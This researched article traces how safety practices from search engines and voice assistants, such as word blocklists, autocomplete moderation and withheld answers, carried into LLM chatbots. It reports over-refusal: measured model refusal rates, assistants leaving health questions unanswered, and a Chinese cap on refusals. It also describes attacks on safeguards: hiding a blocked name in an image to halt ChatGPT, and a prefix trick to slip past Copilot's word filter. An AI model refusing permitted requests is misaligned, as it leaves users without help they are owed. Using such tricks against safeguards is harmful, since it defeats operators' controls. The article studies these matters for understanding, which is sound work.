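# Which Safety Lessons from Search Engines and Voice Assistants Carried into the Era of Large Language Models

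## How did search engines and voice assistants protect users from 2010 to 2022?

A web search engine takes a few typed words and returns a ranked list of web pages. A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, takes a spoken request and either carries it out or answers it aloud. Between 2010 and 2022, these were two of the main ways people asked computers questions. Some of the questions and some of the answers on the web were dangerous. The companies dealt with this piecemeal by hiding offensive suggestions, sorting queries into sensitive categories, holding health pages to a higher standard, withholding answer boxes and writing fixed replies for assistants to speak. Since late 2022, a growing share of the same questions has gone to products built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write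 their own answers.

The main products were released between 2010 and 2024. In 2010 Google introduced Instant, which showed results while the user was still typing, and in 2011 Apple put Siri on the iPhone. In January 2014 Google introduced featured snippets, answer boxes that show text its software copies from a single web page. Later that year Amazon began selling the Echo, a smart speaker that runs Alexa. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews to its US results. These are answer boxes that show text an LLM writes from several web pages.

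### A question typed into a search engine

Suppose someone in 2018 typed "how much ibuprofen is too much" into Google. Most people who ask this presumably have a headache or a feverish child, but a few may be thinking of harming themselves and would type the same words.

Google did much of the work of answering a search before the user typed it. Its crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, fetched the pages, and its software filed each one under every word on it. Google's *How Search organizes information* compares the resulting index to the one at the back of a book and puts its size at hundreds of billions of pages. Google could keep a page out of all search results by leaving it out of the index, but it did so sparingly.

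When a user typed "how much ib", the search box suggested ways to finish the query. This feature, known as autocomplete, allowed a safety measure to act before the user had finished asking. *How Google autocomplete works in Search* (2018) explained that Google's software drew suggestions from real searches, picking common and trending ones and taking account of the user's location and earlier searches. Google barred hateful, violent or sexually explicit suggestions, with an exception for medical, scientific and sex-education topics, and it also barred suggestions involving dangerous activity. It used automatic filters to catch them and in 2017 added a link for reporting any that got through. When Google upheld a report, it also tried to remove closely related suggestions, which sometimes delayed the removal. These rules applied only to suggestions, so users could still type and submit the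 whole question themselves.

These filters had to handle many unfamiliar queries, since about 15 percent of the queries that reached Google each day were new to it. A blocklist, a fixed list of words or phrases that a system suppresses, cannot anticipate them all. It also mishandles ambiguous language. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from Pinterest, a site where people search for and collect images. "Pot" can mean marijuana, but "instant pot meal" is about cooking. "Wake and bake" is about marijuana, though it contains no suspicious word.

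Pinterest used a query classifier, a model that sorts a request into a category before the system responds. To collect training examples, the team started with 20 queries about drugs and looked at what else people searched for in the same sitting. Someone who looks up an instant pot meal tends to go on to other recipes, so neighboring searches can show what a query means even when its own words do not. The team's software scored every query by its neighbors, kept the high-scoring queries as examples of drug queries and the low-scoring ones as examples of everything else, and discarded those in between. This expanded the original 20 queries to 15,670, more than 99 percent of which were correctly identified as being about drugs.

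The finished classifier ran in a central service that checked suggestions for every Pinterest feature before users saw them. A separate mechanism handled urgent blocking, because retraining the model was too slow a response to new threats. The classifier still missed some queries from its own training examples, such as "durban poison", an obscure name for a strain of marijuana, so Mahabal and colleagues proposed loading a lookup list of those exceptions alongside the model. They reported that their method cut unsafe suggestions by 90 percent. Pinterest was measuring its own product, and the figure covers what it suggested, not what people went on to search for or find.

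Google would put the ibuprofen question in a category called "Your Money or Your Life", which it introduced in 2014 for topics that can affect a person's health, finances or safety. *How Google Fights Disinformation* (Google, 2019) explains that when the company's algorithms detected such a query, they gave more weight to signs of expertise, authority and trustworthiness in ranking the results. Classification could also trigger a crisis notice, a box with a helpline or other help, if the wording suggested that the user was in danger.

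Ranking software then put the candidate pages in order. Google acknowledged that its software could not judge whether a page was true, so the software relied on signals that correlate with reliability. The best known is PageRank, which treats links from other sites as a sign of authority. During breaking news, the system favored authority over freshness, since rumors tend to appear online before reporters have established much. Other software looked for spam, meaning pages that use deceptive methods to rank higher, and demoted or removed it. A human team handled the rest.

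People's main role in search ranking was to evaluate results. Google paid quality raters to judge results against written guidelines and asked them to apply stricter standards to pages about health and money. Raters compared results side by side, with and without a proposed software change. Google used their preferences to decide whether to launch the change, not to adjust the ranking of individual pages. In 2017, the company ran more than 200,000 experiments, which led to about 2,400 changes.

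The search engine next had to decide whether a feature such as an answer box should appear at all, a decision called triggering. The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news* (2017) cited data from MozCast, a tracking tool, showing that Google attempted a direct answer on almost 20 percent of 10,000 sampled queries. The ibuprofen question seems a natural candidate for a box, because a sentence or two from a medical site might answer it. The bluntest protection was to show no box. After some embarrassing snippets in 2017, Google wrote in *A reintroduction to Google's featured snippets* (2018) that its systems had become better at spotting queries likely to bring up poor material, and that it might withhold the snippet in those cases.

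Google did not allow featured snippets (boxed answers) that were sexually explicit, hateful, violent or harmful, or that lacked expert consensus on matters of public interest. When a snippet broke these rules, Google removed it but left the page itself among the ordinary links. According to Google's current help page, *How Google's featured snippets work*, a site with many violations loses all its snippets.

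Google intervened least in web results. It removed pages where the law required it, as with child abuse imagery and copyright infringement, and under a few narrow policies, such as one on sensitive personal information. Users could also turn on SafeSearch, which filters sexually explicit or graphic results. Otherwise, Google declined to rearrange results by hand. Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful*, from about 2019, justifies the stricter treatment of boxes and suggestions on the grounds that Google highlights them or shows them to people who did not ask for them. The company's help page on search features similarly warns that users may take the presentation as a sign of greater quality or credibility. The rules on that page cover anything "spoken aloud" but not web results.

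Google could be cautious with suggestions and snippets without depriving users of much. If it withheld one by mistake, someone asking about ibuprofen still had a page of links to choose from.

### The same question spoken to a voice assistant

A smart speaker answers a question about ibuprofen aloud instead of showing a page, and it follows different steps from a search engine. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes these steps for Alexa's "skills", the add-on services that outside developers build. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The software then matches the text to an intent, which is one of the actions the developer has defined, and fills in the details, called slots. For example, a request for a horoscope becomes the intent *GetHoroscope* plus a date. The skill sends back some text, and Alexa reads it out.

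This design protected users largely by limiting what the system could do. Developers listed the intents in advance and supplied sample sentences for each. The speech recognizer also used those sentences, which helped it recognize the requests a skill was built to handle, though a misheard drug name could still cause errors in every later step. When a reply was scripted, a person had written it and could check it before any user heard it. Amazon also isolated skills from one another and from Alexa's own functions. One stated aim was to keep outside developers from degrading the basic service, which had more than 25,000 skills by November 2017.

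Requests that fitted none of a skill's intents caused problems. Jeffress (2018), in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, warned developers that Alexa might match such a request to one of their intents anyway and give an unexpected response. Amazon added a built-in fallback intent for requests outside the skill's scope. Developers could attach a reply that explained what the skill was for and suggested something the user could say. The equivalent for an assistant as a whole was a reply such as "I don't know that".

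Voice assistants could also answer factual questions from the web. Google's speaker, Google Home, read out the featured snippet and named the page it came from, so the rules for featured snippets now covered speech as well. But the listener heard only one answer. As The Outline remarked, nobody wants a speaker to recite ten websites when they ask how many calories are in an orange. Deciding whether to give a snippet at all mattered more on a speaker than on a screen, because the listener had no other results that might cast doubt on a bad one.

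In two studies, voice assistants often left health questions unanswered. *Clinical Advice by Voice Assistants on Postpartum Depression* tested four assistants on 14 questions. Siri spoke an answer to 5 and Alexa to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few questions. In 8 of the 9 cases where Siri gave no spoken answer, it ran a web search and offered links. Microsoft's Cortana did so in only 2 of 6. Although Alexa spoke an answer to 11 questions, it gave clinically appropriate advice on only 4 of the 14, and the other three assistants did so on fewer. In *Evaluating Smart Assistant Responses for Accuracy and Misinformation Regarding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, Google Assistant answered none of the queries, which avoided spreading misinformation but gave users no help with their questions about the vaccine.

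### How an LLM chatbot differs

An LLM chatbot composes its reply to the ibuprofen question piece by piece, from patterns the model learned in training. No developer wrote the reply beforehand, and it need not appear on any web page. The chatbot may search the web first and base its statements on what it finds, which is called grounding, or it may use no source, as ChatGPT did when it first came out. It also holds long conversations, so the question may come after thirty messages about a terrible week, and the right reply may depend on all of them. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) explains that a platform can take down content that already exists, but has to prevent or redirect generated content as the model creates it. The paper separates measures that shape the model's behavior, such as the choice of training data and further training on human feedback,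 from filters and instructions that a company adjusts once the product is running. Everything in a chatbot's reply has the prominence that Google's rules treated as a reason for strictness. The lightly governed list of links is gone, so if the model declines to answer, the user may have nothing else to turn to on the page. AI Overviews are a hybrid, since an LLM writes the text but Google still decides whether to show it and puts links below.

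### When a lesson counts as carried over

A chatbot safeguard may resemble an older one from search even if nobody learned from the older one. It therefore helps to distinguish safeguards that were carried over directly, those that were reinvented, and those that are merely similar.

Direct carry-over means that someone reused an earlier practice in an LLM product and left a record of it. The record might be a paper that names a borrowed word list, a help page that applies existing search rules to generated answers, or an account of the same team or tool moving to an LLM product. A practice still counts if it changed, such as by gaining a new threshold or a wider scope. Common ownership is not enough evidence. Google runs both a search engine and the Gemini chatbot, so a rule could plausibly have passed from one to the other, but shared ownership does not establish that it did.

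A new practice counts as a reinvention if it does the same job as an older one and no document links the two. Showing that they do the same job requires describing the inputs, decisions and results of both. For example, a classifier that screens drug requests before a chatbot replies would qualify if it worked much like Pinterest's and no document connected them. The label is always somewhat provisional, because companies publish little about their internal systems and engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them without documenting the transfer. Some apparent reinventions are therefore probably carry-overs that nobody recorded.

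Mere resemblance covers practices that look alike but do different jobs. Alexa's "I don't know that" sounds like a chatbot's refusal to do what a user asked, but Alexa gave that reply because it had found no match for the request. A chatbot that refuses can often produce the answer, but its training or filters have steered it away from doing so. Counting refusals as a lesson from voice assistants would require evidence that the earlier fallback informed the later rules on when to decline, or at least that both were solving the same problem.

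## What became of the lists of blocked words?

Google Instant launched on September 8, 2010, and within three weeks some users were compiling lists of the words that made it go blank. The best-known list came from *2600*, a hacker magazine. *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* (Boulton, 2010) reports that it included "amateur", "lesbian" and "bisexual", along with "barenaked ladies", the name of a band. "Sadist", "feminazi" and "commie" worked normally. *2600* invited readers to type "puppy", which filled the screen with results, and then "bitch", which produced nothing until they pressed Enter.

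Pressing Enter still brought up results for any of these words, so Google was withholding only the preview. *2600* still objected that Google had built a tool it could use to suppress things. Google replied that its removal policies were narrow, and that the job was "not as simple as blacklisting particular terms and phrases". Because it handled more than a billion searches a day, it left removals to algorithms. These examined combinations of words across languages, so they could remove an English phrase that happened to contain the transliteration of an offensive Russian word. They could also remove a query that broke no rule if its results looked pornographic.

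That last rule may explain "lesbian" and "bisexual" better than a master list would, since many of the pages that ranked for those words in 2010 were presumably pornography. A Google employee quoted by Search Engine Roundtable called the "lesbian" case a bug. "Bisexual" took longer to fix. Dharamsi (2012), in *Google Unlocks The Search Term “Bisexual”*, reported that Google had just unblocked the word after blocking it since late 2009. Yet in 2014 International Business Times' *Google Autocomplete Still Blocking ‘Bisexual’* reported that suggestions still disappeared as a user typed the word, while "lesbian" and "transgender" produced plenty. The 2012 fix was therefore either partial or temporary.

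### A list for suggestions becomes a list for training data

Google kept its filter internal, but the stock-image company Shutterstock published a similar list online as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock said it used the list to filter its autocomplete and recommendations. It chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the choice was subjective. It invited outsiders to add to the list, which grew to cover 28 languages and variants, including Klingon. Anyone could reuse the list under a free license and install it with a single command.

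Google researchers later used the English list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web text for training language models. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages not clearly in English, and every page that contained any word on the list. Google then used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time.

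The list carried over directly, since the C4 team acknowledged using Shutterstock's file, but its purpose changed. Shutterstock had picked words it would rather not suggest to customers, who could still search for them. The C4 team used the same list to decide which pages a model would learn from.

Someone who typed "lesbian cervical screening" into Google in 2010 would have seen the suggestions stop partway through the first word. Pressing Enter would still have brought up the results, including, if it ranked well, a clinic's page explaining that women who only have sex with women still need the test. The user needed one keypress to get past the mistaken block, and could see that it had happened.

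C4's filter removed the same page because its list of blocked words contains "sex". One match anywhere removed the whole page, including the paragraphs on how often to have the test. Someone who later questions a model trained on C4 cannot press Enter to get the page back and has no way of knowing it is missing. Losing one page hardly matters, since a model can learn the same facts elsewhere, but the filter removed every page that used the word, and it is hard to write about sexual health without it.

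Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured how much text the word filter removed from C4 by comparing it with a version made without the filter. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), or about a fifth of the text. The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. A single listed word was enough to remove a page, and longer pages have more chances to include one.

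Dodge and colleagues examined a random sample of 100,000 removed pages to find out what they were about. They used software to group the pages into 50 clusters based on each page's most distinctive words. Only 16 of the clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31 percent of the pages, so most of what the filter removed was not pornography. Other clusters were about science, medicine, health, law and politics. The remaining 69 percent of removals were not necessarily mistakes, because a page that resembles a legal document can still contain abuse, and the list also targeted slurs.

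The team next searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

This score is zero when a word's appearance on a page is unrelated to the page's removal, and rises as the two coincide more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation scored highest. The researchers then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of the pages mentioning "lesbian", 22 percent were inoffensive or non-sexual, as were 36 percent of those mentioning "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is small, and most of its pages were the kind the C4 team meant to remove.

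The largest disparities were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues could not know who wrote each page, so they used a model that estimates which variety of English a text resembles. The filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English and 7.2 percent in a catch-all category.

These labels are unreliable. The dialect model was trained on 60 million tweets, using US census data on race and ethnicity for the places they came from. Web pages are not much like tweets. The model may also associate some of the blocked words with African American English, which would exaggerate the gap. The word filter was not the main reason C4 contained so little of the dialect. African American English made up only 0.07 percent of the finished corpus, and restoring every page the filter removed would raise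 that to only about 0.11 percent.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build such corpora. They argued that whether a word is offensive depends on who is using it and where, and that a hateful page can contain none of the words on a list. They also expected models trained on C4 to work less well on text by and about minorities, though they did not train a model to check.

### SafeSearch in place of a word list

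DeepMind, Google's sister company, acted on this criticism within the year. In 2021 it presented Gopher, then among the largest language models. To prepare the training data, DeepMind ran its collection of web pages through SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, and dropped the pages it flagged. SafeSearch weighs several signals about a page, so a single word is not necessarily enough to exclude it. DeepMind chose it over a word list because such lists had been found to remove inoffensive material about minority groups.

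DeepMind's use of SafeSearch to filter Gopher's training text was a second direct carry-over from search. It was probably better than the list of blocked words, although DeepMind did not report how many harmless pages SafeSearch removed. The older list still affected Gopher, because about a tenth of the model's training text came from C4, which had been filtered with that list.

DeepMind filtered explicit material out of Gopher's training data. It considered filtering out toxic text as well, meaning rude or hateful language, but decided against it because earlier research had found that such filters introduce biases against marginalized groups, and because some uses of a model require it to recognize abuse. In DeepMind's tests, the largest version of Gopher could pick out toxic comments moderately well after seeing 20 examples, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.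 The smallest versions did no better than guessing. These results are evidence that larger models recognize toxicity better, but they do not establish that training on toxic text helps.

The decision had a drawback. When researchers gave the models a toxic opening, the larger ones were more likely than the smaller ones to continue with toxic text. But there was little toxic text to remove, as a standard classifier flagged 0.8 percent of the sampled training passages.

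By 2025, researchers were again using word lists to filter training data, but with a different target and a smaller role. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of a language model. In one version of their filter, software flagged documents containing certain technical terms, and a classifier then decided which of those documents to remove. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to train the dangerous knowledge back in, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use such knowledge if someone supplied it in the prompt.

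OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, the downloadable models it released in August 2025. It reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o but published little about how they work. Companies that don't let people download their models tend to disclose even less, so it is hard to say how common word lists still are.

### Lists around finished products

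A company can also put a list between a finished model and its users. GitHub did this in 2021 with Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code as a programmer types. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. GitHub had stored them as hashes, scrambled codes that are easy to compute from a word but hard to turn back into one. This kept people from reading the list directly, but anyone could hash a guess and look for a match.

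Copilot's filter covered both what programmers typed and what the tool produced. Along with offensive terms, it blocked "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect anyone.

Programmers using Copilot ran into the same problem as searchers in 2010. In a GitHub discussion titled *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users blamed banned words for the interruptions. One worked in fashion, where age and gender are ordinary categories in a company's data. Another suggested putting "x_" in front of the troublesome word. This serves the same purpose as pressing Enter did in search, but it is clumsier because the programmer must first work out which word is to blame. No published document links Copilot's list to one from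 search, so on present evidence it is a reinvention.

OpenAI's list was much shorter, but each entry did more damage. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

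The block on Hood's name was probably the first. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and both Ars Technica and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* connect the block to that threat. Turley had also complained publicly about false claims. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, but did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

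The filter was separate from the model. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface could mention all of these people without trouble. In ChatGPT, a match ended the session whatever the conversation was about, so a teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list.

Outsiders could also set off the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the AI company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had not spotted the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it. Google Instant's filter did not have this weakness because it responded to what users typed themselves, whereas a chatbot also processes pages and pictures made by other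 people.

Google had earlier blocked a word in Google Photos because it could not trust its model. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the service had labeled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped using the label. WIRED tested the service in 2018 with tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, though searches for pandas worked. The New York Times still could not find gorillas with it in 2023.

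The block is easy to defend as a trade-off, because the insult was grave and users lost little beyond the ability to search for their zoo photos. But the block, which looked like an emergency patch, was still in place eight years later, and its presence didn't show whether Google had fixed the underlying error.

### Keyword libraries in China

In China, lists of blocked words are part of the state's control of information. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2023 finding more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms operating in the country. Some rules required several words to appear together. A search that matched a rule could return no results, or only results from approved sources.

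China has since written such lists into its requirements for generative AI. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, published security requirements for these services, which include a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries covering 17 kinds of risk. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values", such as inciting the subversion of state power, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Providers are also supposed to filter their training data with a mix of keywords, classifiers and human checks. A national standard that builds on this document took effect in November 2025.

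The same requirements include a check on overblocking, which the American lists lacked. Providers must keep at least 500 test questions that their model ought to answer, on subjects including Chinese history and culture, gender, and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. Providers must still satisfy the state about what counts as a proper answer.

The practice of blocking words clearly continued from search engines to chatbots, but it is less clear whether the lists themselves did. Baidu runs both a search engine and a chatbot, so it probably didn't build the chatbot's keyword library from scratch, but this is a guess.

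### Searches for child sexual abuse material

The best evidence for blocklists comes from searches that few people would defend. In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, publicly called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from finding child sexual abuse material through their search engines. The companies announced their changes that November. *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* (Hui, 2013) reported that Google had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms and would soon extend this to more than 150 languages. According to The Independent, a further 13,000 terms brought up a warning that such images are illegal, along with advice on where to get help.

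Microsoft (2013) said that Bing now kept abuse material out of its results for known terms and displayed its own warnings. Child-protection bodies helped it track new terms as they came into use. Bing also used autocomplete to lead people away from these searches.

Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, estimated that searches for child pornography then fell by 67 percent. He assembled 72 English search terms, keeping a term only if at least three-quarters of the searches related to it were specifically for this material. He excluded "Lolita" because it is also the name of a novel and a perfume. He tracked the terms from January 2011 to August 2014 with Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches.

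He made two comparisons to rule out other explanations. Searches for adult pornography held steady on Google, so there was no general drop in searches for sexual material. On Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar blocking, searches for abuse material neither fell nor rose. The lack of a rise suggests that few people had moved there from Google.

However, the fall began in July 2013, four months before the announcement. Some of the blocking may already have been in place, since Microsoft said it had been strengthening its measures since the summer. But Cameron's demand also made international news that July, and the publicity alone could have scared people off. Google and Microsoft had removed pages from their indexes, filtered results and added warnings over much the same period, so the 67 percent fall cannot be attributed to a list of words.

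Steel also could not tell whether people had stopped looking or had gone elsewhere. He acknowledged that they might have moved to file-sharing or anonymous networks, and The Irish Times reported a year after the changes that most searches for this material were on the dark web. Some people may have stayed on Google and used different search terms. Steel found that about a fifth of the most popular terms had changed between 2009 and 2014, which is why a list like this needs constant updating.

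Pornhub later combined a large, regularly updated database of blocked search terms with a warning and a chatbot. In a British trial, people who used those terms saw the warning, and the chatbot pointed them to a helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* reports that 82 percent of those users did not appear to search for sexual images of children again. Some would presumably have stopped anyway, but the total number of these searches also fell during the trial.

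A list suits this job better than it suited filtering C4, because many of the terms have hardly any innocent use and specialists keep adding new ones. A mistaken warning also does fairly little harm on a search engine, since a journalist or researcher who triggers it can still read the results.

Even so, Google now relies mainly on classifiers to decide when the warning appears, with keyword lists as a supplement (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search and Promoting Help-Seeking*). Between August 2024 and January 2025, the warning appeared for an average of 20 million queries a month, some of them from people looking for news stories.

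In February 2025 Google rewrote the warning in several countries to put less emphasis on reporting images and more on the consequences of searching and on confidential help. Umbach and colleagues compared nine of those countries with five that had no warning, and estimated that the new wording cut the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points. People clicked on an offer of help in 0.73 percent of sessions. Because the study compared a new message with an old one, it did not measure the effect of having a warning at all, or how many of those searches the keyword lists caught that the classifiers would have missed.

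## Did autocomplete's moderation of stereotypes reach chatbots?

A list of blocked words does little against stereotypes, because a question like "are women evil" contains no word worth blocking. In the early 2010s, Google's search box often suggested such questions because it drew on popular searches.

Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, measured how common stereotyping suggestions were in Google's autocomplete. They combined question words with the names of 12 social groups, typed the resulting openings, such as "why are blacks", into Google, and collected 2,690 suggested questions. The questions about Jews and Muslims tended to concern their appearance or behavior, while those about white people concerned their sexual attitudes. The groups with the most negative stereotypes were men, black people and gay people, according to *In the press* (Baker, 2013).

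Mail Online asked in a headline whether Google was making people racist. Potts, one of the paper's two researchers, replied that they had argued nearly the reverse, that users may have made Google racist (CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013)). The researchers had not studied how readers react to autocomplete suggestions and did not claim that people come to believe them. They proposed letting users flag bad suggestions.

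In October 2013 a United Nations campaign put real Google suggestions over the mouths of women in its posters. "Women should" led to "stay at home" and "be slaves". Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, objected that the campaign treated search as a reflection of users' beliefs and so excused the search engine. Noble's best evidence came from search results rather than suggestions. In 2011 a search for "black girls" returned a page of pornography, though the query did not mention sex. Noble blamed commercial interests as well as popularity. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because Google keeps its ranking software private. But even if every suggestion came from users' searches, Google chose to display them, and it already withheld suggestions on other grounds.

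Google's choices became a news story in December 2016, when the journalist Carole Cadwalladr typed "are jews" and Google suggested "are jews evil". It also suggested "are women evil" and "are muslims bad". Google removed the suggestions about Jews and women within hours of hearing about them but left the one about Muslims, and did not explain why (CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016)). It also seemed to have removed "are women equal to men".

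Raicu, in *Autocompleted* (2017), tried similar searches five months later and found that last suggestion was back. "Are jews" now brought up four harmless questions. "Are christians" brought up none at first, then one about eating pork some days later. It is hard to see a rule behind these results. Google's 2018 policy did set one out, which banned hateful suggestions about race, religion, sexual orientation, age and gender, among other traits.

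### Which groups the search engines protected

Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, checked how evenly Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo moderated their suggestions. They took lists of social groups from earlier research on bias in language models, removed the slang and regrouped them to match the traits in Google's policy. They then entered openings such as "why are women so" and examined the content and tone of the suggestions.

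The engines heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but moderated suggestions about age and gender much less. Google's policy also covered age and gender, so the difference came from how Google applied it. DuckDuckGo tended to show nothing for a sensitive group, Google sometimes showed something positive, and Yahoo let most stereotypes through. *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, a set of slides by Leidinger and Rogers from later in 2023, gives examples, including "sensitive" and "controlling" for women and "cheap" for Jews.

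In *Algorithmic probing*, Rogers (2023) reran queries that journalists and researchers had complained about over the years and found much the same order of priorities at Google. Google also moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages.

### The same prompts put to language models

The first comparison with a language model came before ChatGPT. DisinfoLab's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* (2022) tested Google and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on 265 openings such as "women should" and "do atheists". The researchers classified 1,645 completions from each by hand and judged 43.83 percent of GPT-3's to be negatively biased, compared with 30.15 percent of Google's. For Judaism, the figures were 47 and 10 percent.

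Both totals look high partly because the definition of a stereotype included flattering ones and any link between a group and a topic not inherent to it. The comparison probably understates Google's advantage, since DisinfoLab left out prompts that combined two identities because Google offered no completions for most of them. For example, Google completed "can women" but offered nothing for "can black women". GPT-3 had no such filter at the time and only warned about contentious text.

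In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) gave autocomplete-style prompts to seven models trained to chat or follow instructions. The models were publicly downloadable and small even for 2024. The prompts combined more than 170 groups with 12 openings, such as "why are" and "how should", many of them based on Baker and Potts's work. The researchers cut off each reply after 20 tokens.

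The researchers used four measures. The first was refusal, which they detected mainly by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". For the other replies, they used classifiers to measure toxicity (whether the text was hateful or abusive), sentiment (how positive it was) and regard (how well it treated the group in question). They ran every prompt with and without a safety system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer puts ahead of the user's text.

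| Model | Refusals, no system prompt | Refusals, with system prompt | Toxic replies, no system prompt | Toxic replies, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 72% | 99% | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral | 62% | 45% | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40% | 27% | 1 | 8 |
| Zephyr | 18% | 16% | 6 | 7 |
| Sailor | 8% | 9% | 12 | 60 |
| Starling | 7% | 24% | 0 | 1 |
| Falcon | 0% | 0% | 162 | 222 |

Starling refused little and produced no toxic replies without the system prompt, so a model could avoid toxicity while rarely refusing. The refusal rates are rough, however. They were based on stock phrases in the replies, and a second method that used a classifier agreed on only 77 percent of replies. The classifier put Falcon's refusal rate at 29 percent instead of zero. Some of the difference may be because Falcon often produced a stereotype and then apologized for it.

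The toxicity counts also do not measure stereotyping. A toxicity classifier may well not flag a reply that stereotypes Asians as good at math.

The system prompt had mixed effects. Regard scores rose for five of the seven models, but Mistral and Qwen1.5 refused less often with the prompt. Leidinger and Rogers write that toxic replies fell for every model except Sailor and Falcon, but their table shows a decrease only for Mistral. Apart from the increases for Sailor and Falcon, most of the changes are too small to mean much.

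Some of the models' priorities resembled those of the search engines. The models refused most often when a prompt named a people or ethnic group, followed by sexual orientation, and less often for age. Unlike the search engines, they refused least often for religion, although their replies about religious groups were among the most respectful. None of the replies about Jews were toxic, but replies about Muslims were less positive than those about most Christian groups. This resembles Google's uneven fix in 2016. Several models consistently refused prompts containing "gay" but seldom refused those containing "bisexual", a word Google's autocomplete had blocked for years.

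Peoples and ethnic groups also drew the most toxic replies, which surprised the researchers because search engines moderate that category closely. But Falcon produced most of the toxic replies in the study, so the ranking largely reflects that one model's behavior. The categories also differ in size. The study counted 75 toxic replies across 49 peoples and ethnic groups, and 14 across 10 groups in the sexual orientation category, which is about the same number per group.

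One test removed the chat template, the hidden markers that tell a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Without them, a model continues the text, much as autocomplete does. Toxic replies rose from 1 to 136 for Llama 2 and from 0 to 155 for Starling, and refusals dropped below 20 percent for almost every model and category. Only Falcon, which was not trained with a template, improved. A company that used one of these models to write search suggestions could therefore lose most of the protection that chatbot users get.

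This may also explain a reversal in the results for Llama 2. In the slides from November 2023, Leidinger and Rogers reported that GPT-3.5 refused most prompts and Llama 2 showed no moderation at all. A few months later, Llama 2 was the strictest model they tested. They may have left out the template in the earlier test or used a version of Llama 2 without chat training, but the slides do not give enough detail to tell.

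The test carried over directly from search. The researchers reused its question forms and a list of groups arranged around Google's autocomplete policy. No published document connects that policy to the training of the seven models tested, none of which came from Google. The models' refusals have much the same effect as withholding a suggestion, but on present evidence, their developers arrived at this approach independently. The study doesn't show whether Google reused its autocomplete rules in Gemini.

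Newer models still produce stereotypes. Giskard's *StereoTales*, from 2026, had 23 leading models write more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages and found more than 1,500 recurring associations between a trait and a particular group. When 247 people judged how harmful these associations were, every model had produced harmful ones. Most of the harmful stereotypes were specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, so a company that tests only in English would miss many of them.

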